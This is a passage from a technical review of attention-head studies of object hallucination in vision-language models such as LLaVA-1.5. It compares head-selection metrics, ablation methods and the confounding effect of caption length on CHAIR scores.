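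Those three values suggest a likelier explanation, which is that the control used a different version of the adapter, one that stopped even earlier. The unmodified model always took the most probable next word. If the adapted model did too, its caption with a limit of 80 tokens is the beginning of its caption with a limit of 128. Raising the limit could then add hallucinated objects but not remove any, so it couldn't lower CHAIRs from 26.5% to 22.3%. It couldn't shorten the captions either, yet their average length fell from 28.4 words at 64 tokens to 27.6 at 80. In that case, the runs must have differed in some other way, perhaps because they used separately trained versions of the adapter, and the control may have used yet another. The rough estimate of mentions per caption supports this, since it is 2.5 for the adapter in the main test and 1.9 in the control.

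If so, the 30-point gap between selected and random heads overstates what this training usually achieves. In the main test, the adapter's effect was 10.5 points, but that test had no random-head adapter for comparison.

### How shorter captions lower CHAIR

With the adapter and controller together, average caption length fell from 61.1 to 29.6 words. Object recall, the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions, fell from 0.78 to 0.70.

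Shorter captions lower CHAIRs because they give the model fewer chances to make a mistake. If each of *n* object mentions has the same independent probability *h* of being hallucinated, the probability that a caption contains at least one hallucinated object is

$$1 - (1-h)^n$$

With *h* at 0.1, the chance of at least one hallucinated object is 47% for a caption with six mentions and 27% for one with three. CHAIRi would stay at 10% for both if every mention were equally likely to be hallucinated. In practice, later mentions are more likely to be hallucinated, so ending the caption early lowers CHAIRi as well.

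Caption length affects hallucination enough that *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) tests its method with limits of both 64 and 512 tokens. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) reports that InstructBLIP hallucinated about ten times as much in long captions as in short ones.

Training a model to stop earlier can produce a similar improvement without selecting any heads. *Less is More* (Yue, Zhang and Jin, 2024) changed the training loss of LLaVA-1.5-7B so that it no longer discouraged the model from ending a caption early. Captions shrank from 100.6 to 76.2 words and CHAIRs fell from 50.0% to 36.8%, a 26% reduction, while recall fell only from 77.1% to 74.3%. In the main test, the selected-head adapter achieved a 28% reduction by cutting captions by more than half.

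Yue and colleagues also studied what makes the model end a caption. Adding noise to the image made it more likely to stop, while adding a second image or hiding part of the text made it less likely. They conclude that the model compares the text so far with the image. Training the heads involved in this comparison would be an effective way to shorten captions. Some of the 32 heads may be among them, since the selection began with how each head's attention to the image changes over the caption.

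### Captions under the same token limit

To separate hallucination from length, Sandhu and colleagues gave the unmodified model and the combined method the same token limits.

| Token limit | Unmodified, CHAIRs (%) | Unmodified, words | Combined method, CHAIRs (%) | Combined method, words | Reduction in CHAIRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.0 | 49.5 | 21.5 | 27.9 | 23% |
| 80 | 36.5 | 60.8 | 23.0 | 29.6 | 37% |
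| 128 | 51.3 | 84.2 | 21.5 | 43.7 | 58% |

The unmodified model still hallucinates more when a 64-token limit cuts its captions short, so a generous limit that allows longer captions can't be the only reason it looks worse. But even under the same limit, the combined method's captions are shorter, by 44% at 64 tokens and 48% at 128.

The growth from 23% to 58% is weak evidence that the method improves grounding, because a model that had learned only to stop early would produce the same pattern. The growth comes from the unmodified model, whose CHAIRs rises as it writes more, while the combined method's stays near 22%.

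Comparing across rows brings the lengths closer together. The combined method at 128 tokens averaged 43.7 words with a CHAIRs of 21.5%, and the unmodified model at 64 tokens averaged 49.5 words with 28.0%. The 6.5-point difference in CHAIRs is about two standard errors, and six fewer words could account for part of it. It is therefore plausible that the method reduces hallucination beyond the effect of shorter output, but probably by much less than 58%.

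Even this comparison is problematic, because when the token limit rose from 64 to 128, the combined method's captions grew by 16 words but the share with a hallucinated object stayed exactly the same. Either the extra text contained almost no new objects, perhaps because it was repetitive, or these runs also used different adapters. A cleaner test would cut each of the unmodified model's captions to the length of the adapted model's caption for the same image, then compare both CHAIR and recall. Yue and colleagues included truncated captions as a baseline for this reason.

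The controller avoids the length problem because, used alone, it left captions as long as before. At each step it averages the share of attention that the 32 heads give to the image. If this average, $g_t$, is below 0.08, the controller lowers the logit of every object word by $10\,(0.08 - g_t)$. If $g_t$ is 0.03, for example, each of these logits falls by 0.5, which lowers the probability of "fork" from 0.40 to about 0.29 if no other object word is likely. CHAIRs fell by six points in the main test but by only two at a limit of 128 tokens, and the fall in CHAIRi could be due to chance. The study didn't test the controller with random heads, so these results don't show that the choice of heads matters.

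The exact size of the set does not seem important. In a check on 200 images, using only the top 16 heads gave almost the same scores as using all 32.

### Whether a successful edit confirms a localization

Even if the adapter reduces hallucination beyond its effect on length, that would not show that the selected heads were causing the hallucinations. Work on text-only models shows that an edit can succeed far from where the relevant information normally lies.

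Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts that the model GPT-J gets right. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For example, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 when a prompt about the Space Needle ends "is in the city of". Adding noise to the subject lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much of the probability came back. Separately, they edited one layer's weights to make the model output a false answer instead.

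Facts were not easiest to change in the layers where tracing found the largest effects. At layer 6, the usual place to edit this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. When Hase and colleagues redesigned the edit to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, tracing still explained only about 3% more of the variation.

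They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers have built up. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes one way this can happen, in which the edit opens a previously inactive pathway through a layer, whether or not the fact is stored there. A head could likewise learn a new role through an adapter, in which case the adapter's success would not show what the head did before.

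A later study, *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025), is closer to the LLaVA experiment because it also compares selected heads with random ones. Wang and Veitch took a text model with 1,024 heads and selected the 16 whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to these heads' outputs made the model's answers more truthful, and the selected heads clearly outperformed 16 random sets. But when the researchers trained the edit with a preference loss, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to the results of training the output matrices of all the heads. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were each enough on their own.

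Sandhu and colleagues also trained their edit with a preference loss, yet their random heads had no effect. The difference may come from hallucination itself or from the training. Wang and Veitch changed what the heads write, while the LLaVA adapter changed what they attend to and copy. Wang and Veitch also found that edits to fewer heads needed a higher learning rate, up to 20 times higher for a single head. Sandhu and colleagues used the same settings for both sets, which is a fair comparison of one recipe but doesn't show the best result that random heads could reach. Tuning the learning rate separately for the random heads would test whether they could do better.

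Correctly locating where a model stores a fact does not necessarily make an edit work better. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) taught two text models facts about fictitious authors by updating only a random 10% of the vectors that the models' MLPs write, so they knew where the facts were stored. They then tried to remove the facts by changing either those vectors or a different 10%. None of the four removal methods worked significantly better on the vectors used to teach the facts.

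The true location may matter more for how long an edit lasts. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted personal details of invented people in known weights. The best existing removal method suppressed the details well but was barely better than chance at targeting the right weights, with an AUROC of 51.5%. A simpler method given the true location left the fewest email addresses recoverable after further training, but the two methods were equally robust for numeric details. A similar test for LLaVA would be to continue training the adapted model on ordinary detailed captions and measure how quickly hallucination returns.

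Failed edits are also hard to interpret. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) traced wrong plus and minus signs in mathematical answers to the late layers of five text models. The same kind of edit reversed 93% of the errors for one model and task but only 4% for another. Phi-4, whose errors were the hardest to reverse, wrote the sign redundantly across about 15 layers. Likewise, the random-head adapter's failure doesn't show that those heads play no part in hallucination, because other heads may compensate for changes to them.

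For LLaVA, the ablation screen is therefore more direct evidence than the adapter of which heads raise the probability of hallucinated words. It tests the heads without further training, on existing captions, so neither new learning nor caption length can affect the result. A stronger test would ablate all 32 heads together on new images, measure both hallucinated and grounded words, and compare the effect with that of many random sets from the same layers.

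## How far the choice of metric changes which heads are found

Yang and colleagues selected 20 heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and Sandhu and colleagues selected 32 heads of the same model. The two groups scored heads differently, so a head may be missing from a list because of the metric rather than because it is harmless. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) used another metric to find the heads that write the answer shown in the image when the image conflicts with the model's learned associations. For example, a picture might show a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. The table compares the main studies.

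| Study | Quantity scored | Grounded words subtracted? | Change to the head | Word scored | Task | Models | Comparison heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Fall in probability | Yes | Zero ablation | Each object word | Captions | 6 | Random, any layer |
| Sun and colleagues | Fall in probability, divided by its spread | Yes | Removal | Each object word | Captions | 4 | Average head |
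| Sandhu and colleagues | Change in log probability | No | Ablation | Hallucinated words | Captions | 1 | One random set, same layers |
| Qian and colleagues | Increase in log probability | Yes | None (direct readout) | Object word or first answer word | Captions, yes/no, multiple choice | 4 | None |
| *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* | Log probability of the wrong answer minus that of the right one | No | Patching from a neutral question | First answer word | False-premise questions | 5 | Five random sets, any layer |
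| *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* | Share of false counts corrected | No | Mean ablation | Written answer | Counting with a false number | 3 | Random, same layers |
| Vankadaru and DuTell | Direct contribution to the image's answer | No | None (direct readout) | First answer word | Unexpected images | 11 | Up to 20 random sets, same layers |
| Kim and colleagues | Logit minus the vocabulary's average | No | Mean ablation of image input in 75% of heads at once | Answer word | Naming the main object | 10 | Random ranking |

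Only Yang et al. and Sun et al. use similar scores. Most other pairs of studies differ in at least three columns, so a difference between their lists of heads can't be traced to any one choice. Tests that vary one choice at a time are more informative.

### Probability, log probability and logit difference

Suppose switching off head X lowers the probability of one hallucinated word from 0.60 to 0.50, and switching off head Y lowers the probability of another from 0.05 to 0.02. Head X ranks higher if the effect is measured as the drop in probability, but head Y ranks higher if it is measured as the drop in log probability.

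| Scale | Fall for head X | Fall for head Y | Higher-ranked head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.10 | 0.03 | X |
| Log probability | 0.18 | 0.92 | Y |
| Log odds | 0.41 | 0.95 | Y |

The log odds of a word with probability $p$ are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If all other logits stay fixed, the log odds change by exactly as much as the word's own logit.

Probability is the natural scale for counting errors. If the model samples its words, X causes ten extra hallucinations in every hundred tries and Y causes three. Log odds are better for comparing how strongly two heads affect a word, because the change in log odds doesn't depend on the word's starting probability.

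The disagreement is probably milder in captions than in this example. A model that always picks its most probable word rarely writes one with a probability of 0.05, so few such words enter the scores. The disagreement matters more for direct readout, which starts from the intermediate layers, where almost every object word is still improbable.

A logit difference compares the word with a chosen rival. When a head is removed, the log probability of word $w$ and its logit difference from a rival $r$ change as follows:

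$$\Delta \log p_w = \Delta z_w - \Delta \log \sum_u e^{z_u}, \qquad \Delta(\log p_w - \log p_r) = \Delta z_w - \Delta z_r$$

The sum over the vocabulary cancels in the second formula, so anything that raises both words' logits equally does not affect the logit difference. The result therefore depends on which rival word is chosen. Suppose a photograph shows a spoon and a carrot but no fork, and head Z raises the logits of words for cutlery.

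| Next word | Probability with Z | Probability without Z |
|---|---|---|
| fork (absent) | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| spoon (present) | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| carrot (present) | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Removing head Z lowers the probability of "fork" by 0.10. Z scores zero if the metric is the logit difference between "fork" and "spoon", because "fork" is twice as likely as "spoon" both before and after the removal. If "carrot" replaces "spoon", the logit difference falls by about 1.2, which would make Z one of the most important heads in the model.

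For false-premise questions, the factual answer is the obvious one to compare with the hallucinated answer, but captions have no obvious comparison word because many true words could follow "broccoli and a". Kim and colleagues avoided choosing a comparison word by subtracting the average logit of the whole vocabulary, but that average includes thousands of words that could never come next.

A logit difference can also fail to match what the model writes. Vankadaru and DuTell calculated it from only the first tokens of the two answers, so they also scored each complete answer and took the higher-scoring one as the model's decision. The sign of the logit difference predicted this decision almost perfectly in eight of nine models, but less well in Fuyu, whose tokenizer merges words. In three LLaVA models, the decision matched the freely written answer about nine times in ten.

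### How the model's confidence can distort the contrast

If the model is less certain of its hallucinated words, the contrastive score can be wrong for a head that supports all object words equally, and the error depends on the scale. Suppose such a head adds a small amount $\delta$ to the logit of every object word. Its effects on a word with probability $p$ are approximately

$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta, \qquad \Delta \log p \approx (1-p)\,\delta, \qquad \Delta \log\frac{p}{1-p} = \delta$$

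This head does not favor hallucinated words, so its contrastive score should be zero. The table gives the score it would actually get for two invented pairs of typical probabilities.

| Hallucinated word | Grounded word | Contrast in probability | Contrast in log probability | Contrast in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.16δ | +0.40δ | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.09δ | +0.30δ | 0 |

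In the first case, the head looks like a hallucination head under both raw probability and log probability. In the second case, the same head still looks like a hallucination head under log probability, but looks like a non-hallucination head under raw probability.

Dividing by the spread of the effects, as Sun and colleagues do, changes the size of this error but not its sign. Using log odds would remove the error, at least for heads that act in this simple way. Log odds can be calculated from the recorded probabilities with and without each head, so they require no further ablation runs. The average probability of each kind of word would show which row of the table is closer to the real model.

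### Yang and colleagues' sensitivity checks

Yang and colleagues recomputed their contrastive scores with three changes to the method and compared the results by rank correlation.

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Probability and log probability | 0.89 |
| Zero ablation and mean ablation | 0.96 |
| 500 samples and 1,000 samples | 0.93 |

The paper's text calls the first two Pearson correlations, but its figures label all three as Spearman rank correlations. The paper concludes that the method is not very sensitive to these choices and that 500 samples are enough.

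Like the correlations between question formats, these cover all 1,024 heads, whereas the interventions use only the top 20. Even a very high correlation is compatible with two completely different top-20 lists. Suppose a second metric exchanges the heads in places 1 to 20 with those in places 21 to 40 and leaves the rest alone. The rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_h d_h^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \cdot 40 \cdot 20^2}{1024\,(1024^2-1)} \approx 0.9999$$

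where $d_h$ is the number of places head *h* moves and $n$ is the number of heads. The two top-20 lists have no head in common. The opposite can also happen. If a second metric kept the top 20 in place and shuffled the other 1,004 at random, the correlation would be only about 0.06.

Neither extreme is likely. As a rough guide, if both sets of scores followed a normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.89 would mean that the two top-20 lists shared about 12 heads, and a correlation of 0.96 would mean about 15. Yang and colleagues do not report the actual overlap, which could be higher if a few heads score far above the rest.

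The correlation between sample sizes may also overstate how stable the scores are. If the 500 samples were among the 1,000, half of the data was the same in both rankings, and scores made of pure noise would still correlate at about 0.71. Let $s$ be the variance of the heads' true scores and $a$ the variance of the noise with 1,000 samples. The expected correlation is then

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{s + a}{s + 2a}}$$

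A value of 0.93 implies that $s$ is about 5.4 times $a$. Rankings from two separate sets of 500 samples would then correlate at about 0.73, and rankings from two separate sets of 1,500, the number of images used for the main ranking, at about 0.89. These figures are approximate because the calculation treats rank correlations as ordinary correlations.

Comparing two separate halves of the data avoids this problem. For the driving heads, the lists from the two halves shared about 24 of 30 heads. This overlap is more informative about a list than a correlation over every head in the model.

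The value of 0.96 from comparing zero and mean ablation is reassuring for contrastive scores, which take the difference between a head's effects on grounded and hallucinated words. The two methods differ in what they do to the constant part of a head's output. If that part supports both kinds of word alike, the subtraction removes most of the difference between the methods. The value can't be relied on for studies that don't subtract, such as Sandhu and colleagues'.

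### Choosing heads without the subtraction

Yang and colleagues also tested how the choice of metric affects the captions. They picked 20 heads by plain influence on hallucinated words and 20 by contrastive influence, then applied the adaptive cut in text attention to the heads in each group.

| Heads whose text attention was cut | CHAIRs (%) | CHAIRi (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 13.3 |
| Top 20 by plain influence | 41.8 | 11.0 |
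| Top 20 by contrastive influence | 29.6 | 8.8 |

Heads chosen without the subtraction gave less than half the reduction in CHAIRs that heads chosen with it gave. With 500 captions per condition, the 12.2-point gap between the two lists is about four standard errors, so the lists must differ in ways that affect captions.

The contrastive list may have an advantage unrelated to finding the right heads. The subtraction tends to favour heads that attend mainly to text, and the adaptive cut acts on such heads more often. Counting how often the cut acted on heads from each list would show how much this contributes to the advantage.

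Repeating the experiment with heads chosen by log probability or mean ablation would complement the correlations. If CHAIRs also fell to about 30% with those heads, the choice of scale would make little practical difference, even if the lists of heads had only 12 in common.

### Earlier work on patching metrics

Zhang and Nanda had already found in GPT-2, a text-only model, that using probability as the metric can miss heads that suppress the correct answer. If the answer's probability is already close to zero in the corrupted run, restoring such a head can't lower it much further. Logit differences have no such floor. The floor is less of a problem in captions, where the model itself wrote the hallucinated word. Removing a head that opposes that word raises its probability, so the metric can detect the head.

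In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) studied whole circuits, small sets of components that are supposed to account for a behaviour. They found that scores for how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour changed with small details of how they ablated the rest of the model. Kadir and Sonntag cite this result as a caution for work on visual heads.

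*Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes replacing a component's output with the constant that raises the model's average loss least. Zero and the mean are also constants, so neither can raise the average loss less than the optimal one. Kim and colleagues cite the paper when explaining why they used averages instead of zeros. Rescoring LLaVA-1.5's heads with the optimal constant would show whether any of the top 20 rank that high because of the disruption that zeros cause.

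### Tests in vision-language models

Kadir and Sonntag measured how many of the heads found differ when one choice changes. They ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B by attention to a relevant image region and varied the question, the tokens whose attention they read, and the images. The questions were either ordinary ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or asked the model to find an object ("Find the truck."). The images were comic panels or COCO photographs.

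| What changed | Heads shared by the two top-100 lists, median (range) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (two random halves of the data) | 96–99 |
| Images | 84 (78–91) |
| Type of question | 55 (35–79) |
| Tokens whose attention they read | 49 (36–79) |

Two random lists of 100 would share about nine heads, so even the lowest overlap is far above chance. Replacing comics with photographs changed the list much less than rewording the question did. The two halves of the data agreed almost perfectly, so sampling noise can't explain the larger differences.

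Shorter lists can differ even more. In the same model, two published methods for finding visual heads shared only 2 of their top 20. In seven other models, the two methods' top-100 lists shared between 25 and 86 heads. The agreement between two metrics in one model may therefore be a poor guide to their agreement in another.

These numbers describe attention scores, so they don't show how much switching from probability to log probability would change a list of hallucination heads. The model computes attention at every token, while the effect of removing one head is often tiny and harder to measure. Lists based on ablation are therefore likely to agree less between halves of the data than lists based on attention, as the split-half overlap of the driving heads suggests.

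Kadir and Sonntag also tested the heads that two of their lists shared. For lists based on attention from the question's words, blocking the shared heads from attending to the image reduced the model's accuracy, while blocking the heads unique to one list had no reliable effect. The unique groups were smaller (9 to 65 heads), which makes an effect harder to detect, but the result suggests that heads found by more than one method are more likely to be ones the model needs.

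*How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) compares two ways of ranking heads by the effect of changing their output. One uses how far the intervention can raise accuracy above the unmodified model's, and the other uses how much accuracy varies across the whole range of intervention strengths. Head 26 in layer 19 was a good target for improving accuracy, while head 7 in layer 12 responded very clearly to intervention strength. The two rankings select overlapping but different sets, so a head that strongly affects the answer is not always a good place to correct it.

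In one model Vankadaru and DuTell tested, whether they found any effective heads depended on the metric. They ranked heads by direct readout on half of their images, mean-ablated the top 20 on the other half, and counted how many answers switched from matching the image to matching the model's prior. An answer counted as switched if the sign of the logit difference changed.

| Model | Answers switched, top 20 heads (%) | Answers switched, random heads from the same layers (%) |
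|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10.5 | 0.0–1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.3 | 1.8–2.4 |
| Emu3-Chat | 25.2 | 0.7–6.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.8 | 0.0 |

Direct readout worked in seven of the eight architectures tested. In the eighth, Gemma-3, it was judged to have found no effective heads. But when Gemma-3's heads were ranked by the estimated effect of ablating them, the top heads switched more answers than random sets did. Someone using only direct readout could have wrongly concluded that no small group of heads mattered in that model.

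One possible reason is the route the image information takes. In a separate test, more than half of the effect of changing the image passed through the question's tokens in Gemma-3, compared with almost none in Fuyu. Heads that collect information from those tokens may pass it to later heads instead of writing the answer directly, and direct readout does not measure that contribution.

### Layers, random controls and individual heads

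Nearly every metric, including probability, difference in log probability and regression, identifies heads in the middle and later layers. In Vankadaru and DuTell's experiments, information about the unexpected object reached the answer position between 53% and 74% of the way through the network in all eleven models. In the seven architectures where direct readout worked, the median top head came after that point.

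Some of this agreement arises because the metrics all score the word at the position that predicts it, and a head can write visual evidence there only once that evidence has arrived. Direct readout favours late heads even more because it ignores effects through other heads. The counting study is the clearest exception, as it scored the written answer and found many of its top heads in the first layer. Sandhu and colleagues' 32 heads are also spread over 19 of the 32 layers, so "middle to late" describes a tendency rather than a small region of the network.

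Heads chosen by very different metrics also outperform random ones. The strongest evidence comes from studies that drew their random heads from the same layers as the chosen heads. These studies chose heads by ablation scored with log probability for captions, mean ablation for counting, and direct readout for unexpected images.

But the advantage depends on the intervention. Several of Kadir and Sonntag's sets beat random ones when blocked from the image, but none reliably did when forced to attend to one part of it. Vankadaru and DuTell tried to strengthen their 20 heads by tripling the difference between each head's output and its average. On other images from the dataset used to choose the heads, this corrected 12% to 33% of the answers that had ignored the picture and beat random heads in eight of nine models. On a second dataset with the same kind of conflict, the same heads beat random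 ones in only five models.

The specific heads identified are the least stable result. Kim and colleagues' coefficients were similar for photographs, sketches and clip art, so a list of heads can be stable within one task. Qian and colleagues' rankings, however, were almost unrelated across question formats.

Qian and colleagues also reused the heads they had found with POPE on the hallucination questions of MME, another yes/no benchmark. These questions ask about existence, count, position and colour. The total score rose from 540 to 600. The gain is probably real, although the unmodified model's score varied by about 40 points between runs. It is consistent with heads transferring between benchmarks with the same question format, but it is weak evidence about the hallucination heads because the method mainly strengthens heads that favour correct answers.

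Reducing hallucination doesn't confirm that individual heads near the cut-off belong on the list, because the results can stay almost the same when the number of heads changes a lot. When Qian and colleagues varied the number of heads they took from each end of the log probability ranking between 10 and 40, accuracy on POPE's random subset stayed between 87.2% and 88.3%. Sandhu and colleagues got almost the same CHAIR scores with 16 heads as with 32.

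LLaVA-1.5-7B is the best model for a direct comparison, because most of these groups have already scored its heads. Two random top-20 lists would share 0.4 heads on average, so even an overlap of five would be well above chance. A fuller test would score every head on the same captions by probability, log probability and log odds, with both zero and mean ablation, and then cut the attention to text of the heads in each list. Heads found by every metric and heads found by only one could form separate groups, each with its own random controls from the same layers.
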